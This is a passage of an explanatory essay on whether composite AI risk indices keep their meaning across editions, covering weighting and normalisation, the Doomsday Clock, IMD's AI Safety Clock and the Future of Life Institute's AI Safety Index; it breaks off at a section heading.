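# Do composite risk indicators and index scores for AI keep their meaning over time?

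## How a composite index is built and how its meaning can change

A composite index is a single number, grade or setting that combines several indicators or judgements. An indicator is an item scored separately before being combined with others, such as a country's life expectancy or whether a company publishes its safety test results. Governments, researchers and campaigners build composite indices to compare countries, companies or years on matters too broad for any one measurement. The United Nations' Human Development Index is among the best known. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard manual on the subject, cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160 composite indices.

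Some AI indices grade companies on how openly they report or how well they manage severe risks. Others rank models by capability or countries by how they govern AI. Most indices are calculated with a formula, but a board of experts sets the Doomsday Clock by discussion.

Readers tend to compare each edition of an index with the last. An edition is one published round, with its own set of indicators, list of assessed companies or countries, and cutoff date for evidence. If the makers change any of these between editions, the score can change even if nothing in the world has. Drift is a change in what an index measures while its name and scale stay the same. Following an index from the first idea to the published score shows where drift can enter.

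### From a construct to a figure

The construct is what the makers want to measure, such as the danger of nuclear war or a company's transparency. Defining it is the first step. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* warns that defining the concept and its indicators may take up two thirds of the project.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) rates 135 countries and jurisdictions and describes its method in unusual detail, which makes it a good example. It defines responsible AI as developing, using and governing AI so that it respects human rights, keeps people safe from harm, leaves nobody out and benefits the public. This definition is so broad that another team could start from it and choose different things to count. Narrower definitions do not remove the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier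 Safety Frameworks* (2025) places Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while two other indices place Meta lower, because the paper scores written commitments and the other indices cover a wider range of conduct.

Next the makers choose indicators, which can involve a lot of interpretation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turns the companies' broad promises to the US government into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven per promise. One promise, a single sentence covering trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy, children and managing risk, became four indicators.

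How much the choice of indicators matters depends on how they relate to the construct. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reflective from formative measurement. In reflective measurement, the construct causes the indicator readings, as the temperature of a room causes the readings on several thermometers. Removing one thermometer makes the measurement less precise but doesn't change what is being measured. In formative measurement, the indicators make up the construct, so if an index of responsible AI drops environmental impact, "responsible" takes on a narrower meaning. Most indices of risk or conduct look formative, so replacing an indicator usually changes what they measure.

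The next step is scoring. For each of 17 policy topics, researchers working with Adeleke and colleagues look for government frameworks, such as laws, strategies and guidelines. For the type of document alone, a country with no framework gets 0 points, a draft earns 1, a guideline 7, and the strongest binding instrument 12. Features such as public consultation and provisions for implementing the framework add smaller amounts, and government initiatives add up to six more points. The index's makers decided that a guideline should count seven times as much as a draft, and a later team could decide otherwise.

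Raw scores come in different units, so the makers of an index normalise them, which means putting them on a common scale. A common method, min-max, subtracts the lowest score in the group from each score and divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest scores, giving a value from 0 to 1. If the lowest country has 0 points and the highest has 80, a country with 40 points gets 0.5. If a new country with 160 points joins the next edition, the country with 40 points gets 0.25, even though its own points haven't changed. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues note that index makers can fix this by holding the two ends of the scale constant, or by taking them from several years of data together, so that scores can be compared across years.

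Putting different indicators on a common scale also makes it look as if they were measured the same way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) scores ten AI models on seven indicators, using one scale for all of them. The scores draw on company documents, independent tests and governance disclosures, and 13 of the 70 values are estimated. The paper warns that a common scale does not make the underlying test procedures equivalent.

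### Weights and the weighted sum

The last steps are weighting and combining, and most indices do both with a weighted sum:

I = Σ wᵢxᵢ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here I is the index, n is the number of indicators, xᵢ is the normalised score on indicator i, and wᵢ is that indicator's weight in the total. The weights add up to 1. If they are equal, each is 1/n and the index is the ordinary average of the scores.

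The OECD manual calls weights "value judgements" whatever method produces them. It adds that equal weighting is also a judgement, and can hide unequal weights when indicators are in groups of different sizes. This happens in the Global Index on Responsible AI, which gives five subject areas the same weight. Within each area, it gives 60% to government policy, 10% to civil society engagement and 30% to background conditions in the country, then averages the indicators in each of these groups. Background conditions have two indicators for labour and skills, and five for trust and safety. As a result, compliance with labour rights counts for 3% of a country's total (1/5 × 0.30 × 1/2) and cybersecurity for 1.2% (1/5 × 0.30 × 1/5). The index's designers probably did not intend to make compliance with labour rights two and a half times as important as cybersecurity. Adding a sixth indicator to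 the background conditions for trust and safety would reduce cybersecurity's share to 1%, even if the published percentages stayed the same.

A weighted sum also lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, at a fixed rate. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compare a country that scores 0.5 on both of two indicators with one that scores 1.0 and 0.0. The arithmetic mean is 0.5 for both. The geometric mean, which for two indicators is the square root of their product, is 0.5 for the first country and 0 for the second. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.3. In *Aggregation methods*, Caperna (2023) calls the geometric mean the first "less-compensatory" option.

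The difference between the two means grows as a score falls. If both indicators start at 0.5 and one drops to 0.4, the other must rise to 0.6 under the arithmetic mean to keep the index unchanged, and to 0.625 under the geometric mean. If the first drops to 0.25, the other must reach 1.0 under the geometric mean, and below 0.25 no score on the other can make up the loss. The geometric mean seems more natural for an index of danger, since excellent paperwork does little to make up for missing security. However, min-max scaling gives the worst performer on any indicator a zero, and a single zero makes that performer's whole score zero under the geometric mean.

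Adeleke and colleagues keep the arithmetic mean and add a penalty. A country whose government has used AI in ways they class as an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, loses 4% of its score for one documented case and up to 10% for four or more. They write that this stops strength elsewhere from offsetting such failures, but the penalty is too small to ensure that. A country with 80 points and four documented cases would end on 72, still ahead of a country with 70 points and none.

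### Sources of drift

Two editions are comparable when a difference between their figures reflects a difference in the things assessed and not in the way of assessing them. The OECD manual asks for common concepts, definitions and methods over time, or for differences that the makers explain and that users can allow for. Anything else is a break in the series. The ways to break one are numerous:

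- Scope: whole subjects enter or leave, such as climate change or military use.
- Indicators: new items replace or join old ones within the same subject.
- Strictness of standards: the item keeps its name, but a pass now takes more.
- Weights: an unchanged item counts for more or less of the total.
- Raters: different people, or the same people a year later, judge the same evidence differently.
- Evidence available: a company publishes more or less about an unchanged practice.
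- Companies assessed: a change in who is on the list moves the average.
- Units of the scale: points become letters, or 100 comes to mean the best performer of the year.
- Response of those being measured: companies work on the indicator and neglect the thing it stands for.

Several of these changes usually happen at once. Between the first and second editions of their index, Adeleke and colleagues went from three subject areas to five and narrowed a group of indicators on universities, firms and campaigners to civil society organisations only. They also began to score what a law contains as well as whether it exists, and moved background conditions from a correction factor into the score itself. Each change has a sensible reason. But they say a difference in scores may come from the country or from the new framework, so they do not compare overall scores across the two editions.

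A change of raters is easy to overlook because the published method can stay word for word the same. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts used a shared codebook to code 445 articles on tests of language models. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If trained specialists with a shared codebook disagree this much, a change of staff between editions of an index could plausibly move its score a few points by itself.

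A government's score might improve if it silenced its critics, because the penalty for unacceptable uses of AI depends on publicly documented cases. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are harder to find where civil society is weak or information is restricted.

The response of those being measured is known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular wording, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern spread in 1997, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, during the COVID-19 pandemic the British government set a target of 100,000 tests a day. The target first referred to tests carried out, and later to the capacity to carry them out. The government announced success while the number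 of useful tests was far lower.

Unlike the other items on the list, Goodhart's law can apply even when the makers of the index change nothing. A company can write a policy because an indicator gives points for having one, and its score rises on the same questions as before. If the index is meant to measure transparency and a company publishes more to score better, the higher score isn't a distortion, because the company has become more transparent. The score can mislead when the indicator is only a proxy, as a written safety policy is for safe conduct.

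### A worked example

A hypothetical index has ten yes-or-no indicators of equal weight. Company A passes six and scores 60%. The next edition adds five indicators, and A passes one of them, so its score falls to 7 out of 15, or 47%. A has done nothing differently, but a newspaper might report that its safety record has worsened by 13 points. Its shared-indicator score, which counts only the indicators in both editions, is still 6 out of 10.

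If a second company, B, enters the index in the second edition and passes 12 of the 15 indicators, or 80%, the index average rises to 63.3%, from 60% when it covered only A. The harder list lowered the average and adding B raised it by slightly more, so the overall rise does not reflect better conduct by any company. The increase from adding B is a composition effect, a change in an average that comes from assessing different companies.

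Any change in an average splits in this way into three parts:

1. Changed practice is the change in the shared-indicator score, averaged over the companies that appear in both editions.
2. Changed indicators accounts for whatever else happened to the average of those same companies on the full lists.
3. Changed membership is what remains after that, and it comes from companies that joined or left.

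The second column of figures below shows the same split if A had also improved, passing seven of the original ten.

| Percentage points | A's practice unchanged | A passes one more of the original ten |
|---|---|---|
| Changed practice | 0 | +10.0 |
| Changed indicators | −13.3 | −16.7 |
| Changed membership | +16.7 | +13.3 |
| Total change in the average | +3.3 | +6.7 |

In the second case, the change in the headline score is smaller than the real improvement on the old questions. With other numbers, it could just as easily be larger or have the opposite sign.

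The split has two weaknesses. First, the sizes of the second and third parts depend on the order of the calculation. If B passes nine of the original ten indicators, bringing B in first, on the old list, adds 15 points, and the new indicators then subtract 11.7, compared with 16.7 and 13.3 in the table. Changed practice is zero either way. The second weakness is more serious: "changed practice" also includes anything else that can change a score on a shared indicator, such as stricter raters, better evidence, or companies that have learned how to score well. Two indicators with the same wording are comparable only if people scored them in the same way.

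Adeleke and colleagues account for this in their own comparison. Of their 38 indicators, 14 have a counterpart in the first edition. For initiatives, they compare only whether at least one exists, because the earlier researchers could record just one government action while the later ones could record several. Where a definition had changed substantially, they reclassified the old evidence under the new one. The resulting comparison covers much less than the full index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) instead addresses changes in which companies are included, by following the six that appear in every edition.

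### Comparable and valid are different things

The shared-indicator score of 60% is the right figure for judging whether A has changed, but if the five new indicators cover a danger that hardly existed when the makers wrote the first ten, 47% better describes how safe A is today. An index is valid to the extent that its figure supports claims about the construct, and it can have either validity or comparability without the other. Validity is often missing from the start. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78% of the articles defined what their test was meant to measure, almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of all the articles offered evidence that the test measured it.

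The best-documented case in which the two properties diverged comes from American schools. In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey of what pupils know, showed large, unexplained falls in reading among 9- and 17-year-olds compared with 1984. Officials distrusted the result, held it back and tested again in 1988, when scores returned to their 1984 level. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reported that the official analysts concluded the falls probably came from placing the 1984 questions in a different context, though they admitted that nobody fully understood them. The analysts advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

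Following that advice can make a measure worse. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a science question about acid rain that stayed in the survey from 1978 to 1988. Pupils found it easier over time, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because they knew more science. Although its wording had stayed the same, the question had become a worse measure of scientific proficiency. Zwick (1992) describes the general dilemma as how to measure change while keeping up with new curricula and testing methods.

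The survey's managers responded by running two assessments. The long-term trend series repeats the old questions and procedures so that scores stay comparable, although teaching has moved away from the content it covers. The main series changes with the curriculum, so its scores often cannot be compared with those from its own earlier rounds. Versions of a test can be linked through material they share, but only if the changes stay small. The two series also sometimes give different results. In the 1996 science results, Kolen found a wider gap between boys and girls in the trend series than in the main series at every age and performance level examined, possibly because the trend series relied more on multiple-choice questions.

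## The Doomsday Clock, from nuclear war to artificial intelligence

The Doomsday Clock is a drawing of a clock face that represents how close humanity is to destroying itself with its own technology. Midnight means global catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded in Chicago in 1945, introduced the Clock in 1947 and now announces its position every January. Since 27 January 2026 it has stood at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest setting in its history.

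The Clock combines judgements about nuclear weapons, climate, biology and other technologies in one figure, without fixed indicators or weights. When its keepers changed what midnight covers, they continued the single series on the same scale. The managers of the American school survey, by contrast, kept asking the old questions alongside the new ones.

### From a magazine cover to 85 seconds

The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the first Doomsday Clock for a cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and she set it at seven minutes to midnight because "it seemed the right time on the page". The setting did not measure anything, and the Bulletin calls the design purely aesthetic in *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The hand first moved in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Eugene Rabinowitch, the magazine's editor, consulted colleagues and changed seven minutes to three,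 which made the arbitrary first setting the reference point for a scale.

Rabinowitch decided every move until he died in 1973, when the board of directors took over. In 2008 a vote divided that board in two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board*. One of the two new bodies, the Science and Security Board, has set the Clock ever since. These are the main settings:

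| Year | To midnight | Who set it | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 min | Langsdorf, as artist | Looked right on the cover |
| 1949 | 3 min | Rabinowitch | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 min | Rabinowitch | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 min | Rabinowitch | Treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1980 | 7 min | Board of directors | Stalled arms control, resource crises, irrational politics |
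| 1984 | 3 min | Board of directors | US–Soviet dialogue almost stops |
| 1991 | 17 min | Board of directors | End of the Cold War, deep cuts in arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 min | Board of directors | North Korean test, fears about Iran; climate change now counts |
| 2010 | 6 min | Science and Security Board | Copenhagen climate conference, new arms talks |
| 2018 | 2 min | Science and Security Board | Nuclear war, climate change, misuse of information technology |
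| 2020 | 100 sec | Science and Security Board | The same, with leaders abandoning treaties |
| 2023 | 90 sec | Science and Security Board | Mostly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 sec | Science and Security Board | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 sec | Science and Security Board | Aggressive great powers, collapsing cooperation |

The hand has moved 27 times, 19 of them towards midnight. The move of 2010 is the only retreat since 1991.

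In 1991, after a vigorous debate, the directors set the clock to 17 minutes to midnight. That didn't fit on Langsdorf's original drawing, which showed only the last 15 minutes before midnight. The directors could move the hand beyond the drawing in that direction, but they can't move it past midnight.

### What midnight came to include

For its first three decades the Clock was about nuclear war, and other events counted because they might lead to one. When the Bulletin moved the Clock in 1968, for instance, it cited the wars in Vietnam, Kashmir and the Middle East, which could have grown into wider wars fought with nuclear weapons.

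Rabinowitch wanted the Clock to show basic changes in the danger of the nuclear age, not the ups and downs of international politics. The hand therefore stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and next moved back to 12. The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that the Clock stood farther from midnight that year than in the far calmer year of 2007. Rabinowitch's definition partly answers the objection, since a 13-day crisis is not a lasting change. The 1962 and 2007 settings also cover different dangers, which answers the rest.

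The reasons given for moving the Clock began to widen before 2007. In 1980 the magazine's editors explained the move to seven minutes to midnight by citing a drift towards disaster "in almost all realms of social activity". They criticised the two superpowers for failing to disarm, but also cited resource crises, irrational conduct by states and peoples, and international institutions too weak to contain political crises. The Clock's official subject did not change, but its earlier settings were less purely about nuclear risk than later summaries suggest.

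In 2007 the directors officially widened the Clock's scope to include climate change and rapid developments in the life sciences and other emerging technologies. (Some accounts date the change to 2008, the year of the new Board.) In the same announcement they moved the hand from seven minutes to midnight to five, citing North Korea's first nuclear test and Iran's nuclear ambitions. Because the scope and the world changed together, readers can't tell from the single setting how much of the two-minute move was due to each. A nuclear-only setting for 2007 would have served as a shared-indicator score, but the magazine's history of the Clock doesn't include one.

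In 2018 the Board added warnings about disinformation and the misuse of information technology, and by 2020 it was calling information warfare a "threat multiplier" that weakens society's ability to respond to nuclear war and climate change. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) adds "mirror life", synthetic bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade the normal controls on growth and spread through every ecosystem. It also calls the rise of autocracy a "threat accelerant", though not an existential threat in itself.

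As the Clock's subject changed, so did the people who set it. A committee replaced a single editor with a wide network, and the present Board has 18 members, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. They meet twice a year and consult colleagues and a Board of Sponsors that includes several Nobel laureates. Under an earlier president of the magazine, the members already included atmospheric scientists, a microbiologist and a cyber policy specialist as well as experts on nuclear weapons. Recruiting people who know the new subjects makes sense, but a committee with a specialist for each danger could plausibly find something alarming in every field.

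The Board first treated AI as one of several "disruptive technologies", and had named it in that group by 2019. The opening paragraph of the 2026 statement lists AI beside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. The Board warns that AI could help people design pathogens that humans have no effective defence against. It criticises the United States, Russia and China for building AI into their armed forces, and the Trump administration for revoking an executive order on AI safety. It also expects AI to spread false information and so undermine the public discussion needed to address other threats. The Board recommends that the three countries hold talks on military AI, especially its use in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

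A longer section, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), treats military uses of AI in logistics and planning as relatively benign and its use in decisions to use weapons as the main worry. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear weapons, though AI might be part of the systems that support that decision. The Board replies that relying too heavily on systems nobody can inspect could be dangerous even with a human in the loop.

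Both texts treat AI mostly as something that makes other dangers worse, and neither discusses AI systems that escape human control. The Board's chair, the physicist Daniel Holz, went further in September 2026, calling AI an extremely urgent threat and comparing it to the power of the atom, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026). If the Board gives AI more weight in its next setting, readers won't be able to tell from the clock whether AI has become more dangerous or the members have changed their minds about an existing danger.

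### Why a longer list of threats raises the total

Suppose that midnight means any one of several catastrophes, and that a dial shows the probability that at least one of them begins within a year. If threat i has probability pᵢ, the chance of escaping it is 1 − pᵢ. For independent threats, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of these terms, so the combined risk P is

P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

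The probabilities in the next table are invented to show the arithmetic, and they are not estimates by the Board or anyone else.

| Threats on the list | Invented probability of the newest threat | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1.0% | 1.00% |
| … and climate catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.50% |
| … and engineered pandemics | 0.3% | 1.79% |
| … and AI | 0.5% | 2.28% |

The combined risk more than doubles while the danger of nuclear war stays at 1%. If that danger then halved to 0.5%, the combined risk would be 1.79%, still far above the 1% at which the series began. Someone comparing the first and last figures would conclude that the world had become more dangerous, even though the only threat counted in both editions had halved.

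This holds for any probabilities. Adding a threat with probability p to a list whose combined risk is P gives a new total of P + (1 − P)p. Since (1 − P)p cannot be negative, adding a threat cannot lower the total.

The Board's own account of the threats makes it doubtful that they are independent. If AI in a command system makes nuclear war more likely, that danger belongs in the probability of nuclear war, and entering it again under AI counts it twice. Such overlap makes the true total smaller than the formula gives, but adding a threat still cannot lower the total, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never less than the chance of any single one.

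Nobody on the Board uses this formula, so it shows only the direction in which widening the Clock's scope pushes an honest estimate of the total. The members might have compensated, knowingly or not, by requiring worse news for each move towards midnight. The record is consistent with a push towards midnight but does not prove one. The hand stood at seven or more minutes to midnight for about 40 of the Clock's first 60 years, and it has never been more than six minutes away since the scope was widened in 2007. But arms control between the United States and Russia broke down over the same period, which would have moved a purely nuclear clock towards midnight too.

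The wider total may still be more valid, because a Clock that left out engineered pathogens in 2026 would be a worse measure of the danger of catastrophe from any source.

### Fast wars, slow warming and a dial with no room

Nuclear war and climate change also differ in speed. The 2016 Scientific American column *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* argues that a clock counting down to midnight therefore suits only nuclear war. A nuclear war could in principle devastate the world within hours of a decision, whereas even in the worst case Greenland's melting ice sheet would take a century or more to raise the sea by 20 feet. One minute on the clock could therefore stand for anything from a day to a hundred years.

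Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, made a related argument in 2023 in the Los Angeles Times piece *Nuclear threats?*. Scholars call climate change a slow disaster. It makes the world steadily harder to live in and has no single moment at which everything ends, so Wellerstein thinks a graph of rising temperatures represents it better than a clock. He adds that even nuclear war would leave many survivors and that midnight would not be the end of history.

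The magazine's former president, Rachel Bronson, has conceded some of this. She told a University of Chicago podcast that before and after midnight are much harder to define for climate, but defended the metaphor because the climate has tipping points from which there is no return. Midnight would then mean crossing such a point. But Bronson also says people would not feel the effects until years later, so the Board might have to announce midnight some time after it had passed.

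The difference in speed also affects how the Clock's hand can move back. Diplomacy can reduce the danger of nuclear war within a year or two, as it did between 1987 and 1991. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a year of good climate policy only slows the buildup. If the Board weighs the state of the climate heavily, nuclear diplomacy as successful as that of 1991 would not return the Clock to 17 minutes to midnight. Wellerstein doubts that the Board could ever feel confident enough to turn the Clock back on those terms.

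That leaves the hand stuck near the end of the dial. In 1949 Rabinowitch moved it 240 seconds, almost three times the distance now left to midnight. In 2023 the Board responded to the largest war in Europe since 1945 by moving it ten seconds. In The New Republic's 2018 interview *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*, Lawrence Krauss, the physicist who then chaired the Board of Sponsors, agreed with the common remark that "the real estate is shrinking". He said the steps would probably become smaller if the world became more dangerous, because people want some space to remain before doomsday.

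A rule of this kind can keep the hand from ever reaching midnight. If each bad year took away a tenth of the remaining time, 42 bad years in a row would move the hand from 85 seconds to about one second before midnight. The meaning of a second then changes over time. A second had no significance on the 1949 cover, but when the Board moved the hand from 90 seconds to 89 in 2025, it had to tell readers that, so close to the precipice, even a single second should count as a sign of extreme danger.

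Each change to a smaller unit left some room for the hand to move closer to midnight. The hand moved by whole minutes until 2017, when the Board first used a half minute, and the 2020 announcement counted in seconds. Wellerstein expects that milliseconds would look farcical. It is also hard to distinguish a bad year from a worse one on a dial that stays near its limit. The US terror alert colours had the same weakness because they never left the upper part of their scale.

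### Metaphor, warning and measurement

The Clock's keepers have never presented it as a forecast. When the hand first moved in 1949, the magazine told readers that it did not expect atomic bombs to fall within a month or a year, but thought they had reason to be deeply alarmed. Today the FAQ in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* calls the Clock a metaphor and a reminder of perils. Krauss went further and called the number "frankly arbitrary". He explained that a group discusses each question at length and converges on a figure. The purpose, he said, is to alert the public to dangers it would not otherwise consider, because governments won't act on dangers that don't worry voters.

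The magazine says little about how the clock is set. Its editor, John Mecklin, told Scientific American in 2016 that the setting represented the best judgement of top experts and did not come from an equation, but he declined to describe how they reach it, "just because that's the policy". Bronson likewise said in the Walrus article *The Doomsday Clock* that nobody feeds data into a computer to get the time.

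On this view, the written statement contains the substance and the clock's hand draws attention to it. The statements give detail that the dial lacks. For example, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) assesses nuclear danger on its own, conflict by conflict. It recommends that the United States and Russia keep to the limits of their expiring New START treaty, exchange data and begin new talks at once. Readers could compare such sections from different years to judge whether nuclear danger had grown, without using the dial.

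Krauss also argued that the clock's direction matters most, because people can argue more usefully about whether the world is getting more or less dangerous than about an absolute value. This seems right for consecutive years in which similar people judge a similar list of threats. The clock's four-second move toward midnight in January 2026 is decent evidence that the Board's members were more worried than a year before. The argument fails for a year like 2007, when the list changed, and it doesn't justify comparing years far apart.

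Yet Krauss then made such a comparison himself. He said the setting of two minutes was significant because it equalled the closest in 71 years. The Board does the same whenever it announces a record, and in 2020 it declared the situation more dangerous than it had ever been, "even at the height of the Cold War". That may be true, but the clock can't be used to show it, because comparing the settings means comparing one editor's view of the hydrogen bomb in 1953 with a committee's view of many threats. The records mean very little if the figure is a metaphor. For them to mean more, the figure has to be a measurement, and the Board should then explain to readers how it is made.

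Scientific American's columnist proposed a simpler reading, that the Clock measures how worried the Board's members are. Expert worry is a reasonable thing to measure. To track it over time, the Bulletin could ask each member the same questions every year and publish the answers for each threat, noting who had joined or left.

Other critics think the Clock isn't alarming enough. Disarmament advocates writing in Common Dreams (2025) called the one-second move in 2025 a strange and misleading headline for a statement full of dire warnings. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025) described nuclear arms control as collapsing, contacts between nuclear powers as totally inadequate and climate records as broken, yet the Board moved the hand by about 1% of the distance left. The critics think nuclear war is still the greatest danger that midnight represents,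 and they ask how two years of escalation in Ukraine and the Middle East could move the hand by just one second. They suspect that the Board feared looking foolish if the hand came within seconds of midnight and no disaster followed.

They object that readers can't pick out a nuclear warning from a figure that combines nuclear war with other threats, and equally that the clock has little room left to move. They instead promote the Peace Clock of the campaign group CODEPINK, which counts six steps towards complete nuclear disarmament, beginning with a ban on weapons in space and the revival of the 1972 treaty against missile defences. A count of completed steps would be easy to compare from year to year, but it would measure only whether governments had followed the campaign's programme. A crisis could bring the world to the edge of war without changing the count.

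The Clock's defenders mostly offer evidence that it attracts attention, which doesn't show that it changes what anyone does. Krauss said there was little doubt about its global impact, citing its place in the language and in Hollywood. Scientific American's columnist noted that it was among the top trending topics on Twitter on the day of the 2016 announcement, but doubted that anyone would mention it there a day later. Specialists also disagree about the Clock. In 2020, two members of the Board defended it against two security analysts in War on the Rocks' *The Method (or Madness) of Counting the Seconds to Doomsday*, after the host had remarked that it added little of value.

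It is much easier to show that the Clock attracts attention than that it influences people. A test of influence might give some people the statement with the dial and others the statement alone, then compare what they believe and do. Krauss acknowledged that seeing the Clock could make people too frightened and depressed to act, or angry enough to vote, march or write letters.

Robert Rosner, a former chair of the Board, compares the Clock to a canary in a coal mine. A canary is a useful alarm because it is usually healthy. But the Clock has stood at three minutes to midnight or less since 2015, and people who have heard the same warning every January for a decade have little reason to treat the next one as news.

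### IMD's AI Safety Clock

In September 2024 the Swiss business school IMD launched an AI Safety Clock, modelled on the Doomsday Clock, and set it at 29 minutes to midnight (IMD, 2024). The clock covers only uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs well across many kinds of task, acts without human oversight and can affect the physical world. By keeping to one threat, IMD avoids adding up unrelated dangers. Michael Wade, the professor in charge, said the aim was "to raise awareness, not alarm".

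IMD discloses more about its inputs than the Board does. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, the team uses a dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, along with its own desk research and expert opinion. The team assesses AI on sophistication (how well systems reason), autonomy (how far they work without people) and execution (what they can do in the world, including through infrastructure and weapons). It also considers laws and companies' safety policies, which could in principle move the hand back.

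The Clock has only moved forward so far. In its first year it moved to 26 minutes to midnight in December 2024, 24 in February 2025 and 20 in September 2025 (IMD, 2025). The first move followed advances in AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and closer ties between AI companies and the military. For the second, IMD cited cheap and powerful open models such as DeepSeek, along with deregulation in the United States. For the third and largest, it cited OpenAI's GPT-5, the spread of agents in business, humanoid robots and AI weapons. IMD moved the Clock to 18 minutes in March 2026, after four leading laboratories had released major models within 25 days and the Pentagon had declared it would become an "AI-first warfighting force" (IMD, 2026). The Clock still stood at 18 minutes in September 2026.

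The settings are still hard to compare because IMD's account of its method contains no formula or weights. Outsiders can't tell how much of the four-minute move came from GPT-5 and how much from robots, or whether a similar model would count for as much next year. News feeds are also a doubtful input, because journalists now write far more about AI than they did in 2024, and more reports of agents and weapons could push the hand forward even if the systems themselves changed little. IMD doesn't explain whether it corrects for this.

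The definition of midnight has also changed slightly. At the launch, it was the point at which uncontrolled AI could inflict significant harm on humanity. A year later, IMD described it as the moment when AI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests. These points could come at different times, because a system could become uncontrollable well before it was able to do serious harm.

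The evidence has also grown broader. For the March 2026 move, IMD reviewed developments including job cuts at the payments company Block and a UN report on the risk that automation poses to women's employment. These are important effects of AI, but they have little to do with systems escaping control. IMD has said that it expects to update its method regularly and cover more topics, without explaining how it would keep old and new settings on the same scale.

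In its first 18 months, IMD's Clock moved from 29 minutes to midnight to 18. At that rate it would reach midnight around August 2028. IMD has not predicted that date and would presumably reject it, since it describes the Clock as a signal of trends and not a forecast. If a minute has no fixed size, though, the Clock can show only the direction of a trend, not its speed. Nor does the difference between its 18 minutes and the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds show that AI is a small part of the danger, because the two clocks define midnight differently and nobody has established how a minute on one compares with a minute on the other.

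IMD has named some developments that could decide the clock's next move: agents that run continuously across organisations with minimal oversight, models that plan over long periods or coordinate with other AI systems, and a larger role for AI in military decisions. These are close to being indicators. If IMD defined each one precisely and stated in advance how many minutes it would move the clock, outsiders could check the next setting against those rules.

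## The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute

The AI Safety Index is a report card that grades large AI companies from A+ to F on how responsibly they develop and release their systems. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the first edition in December 2024. In the fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

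Unlike the keepers of the Doomsday Clock, who decline to explain how they reach a setting, the institute lists its indicators, publishes its evidence and explains how it combines the grades. Readers can therefore check, step by step, how comparable one edition is with the next.

### How the panel reaches a grade

The institute's staff collect evidence on each company from research papers, company policies, safety tests and press reports. They also survey the companies about matters that rarely become public, such as whistleblower protection and testing by outsiders. They then arrange everything by indicator in grading sheets, under six subject areas called domains.

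A panel of outside experts reads the sheets and gives each company a letter grade in each domain, using that domain's written scale. Reviewers may skip domains outside their expertise. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), an A for risk assessment required a detailed understanding of all the risks of a company's systems, with outside verification. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and an F meant that the company had not seriously engaged with the task.

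The individual indicators have no scores or fixed weights. Each reviewer decides how much each one matters. In the second edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), one reviewer put most weight on how companies treat and govern risks, arguing that if nobody at a company has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot".

The institute converts the reviewers' letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ through 2.0 for a C to 0 for an F. It averages these numbers within each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight. In the third edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), Anthropic's domain scores were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74, which average 2.67. The institute always rounds the published overall grades down, so Anthropic received a C+, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-.

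Anthropic scored 3.74 for sharing information but 1.22 for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities and might escape control. Because the domains count equally, good disclosure offsets a weak plan to control such systems in the overall score.

The domains also contain different numbers of indicators. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four existential safety indicators would count for 4.2% of the total in 2026, and each of the ten information sharing indicators for 1.7%.

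### Four editions

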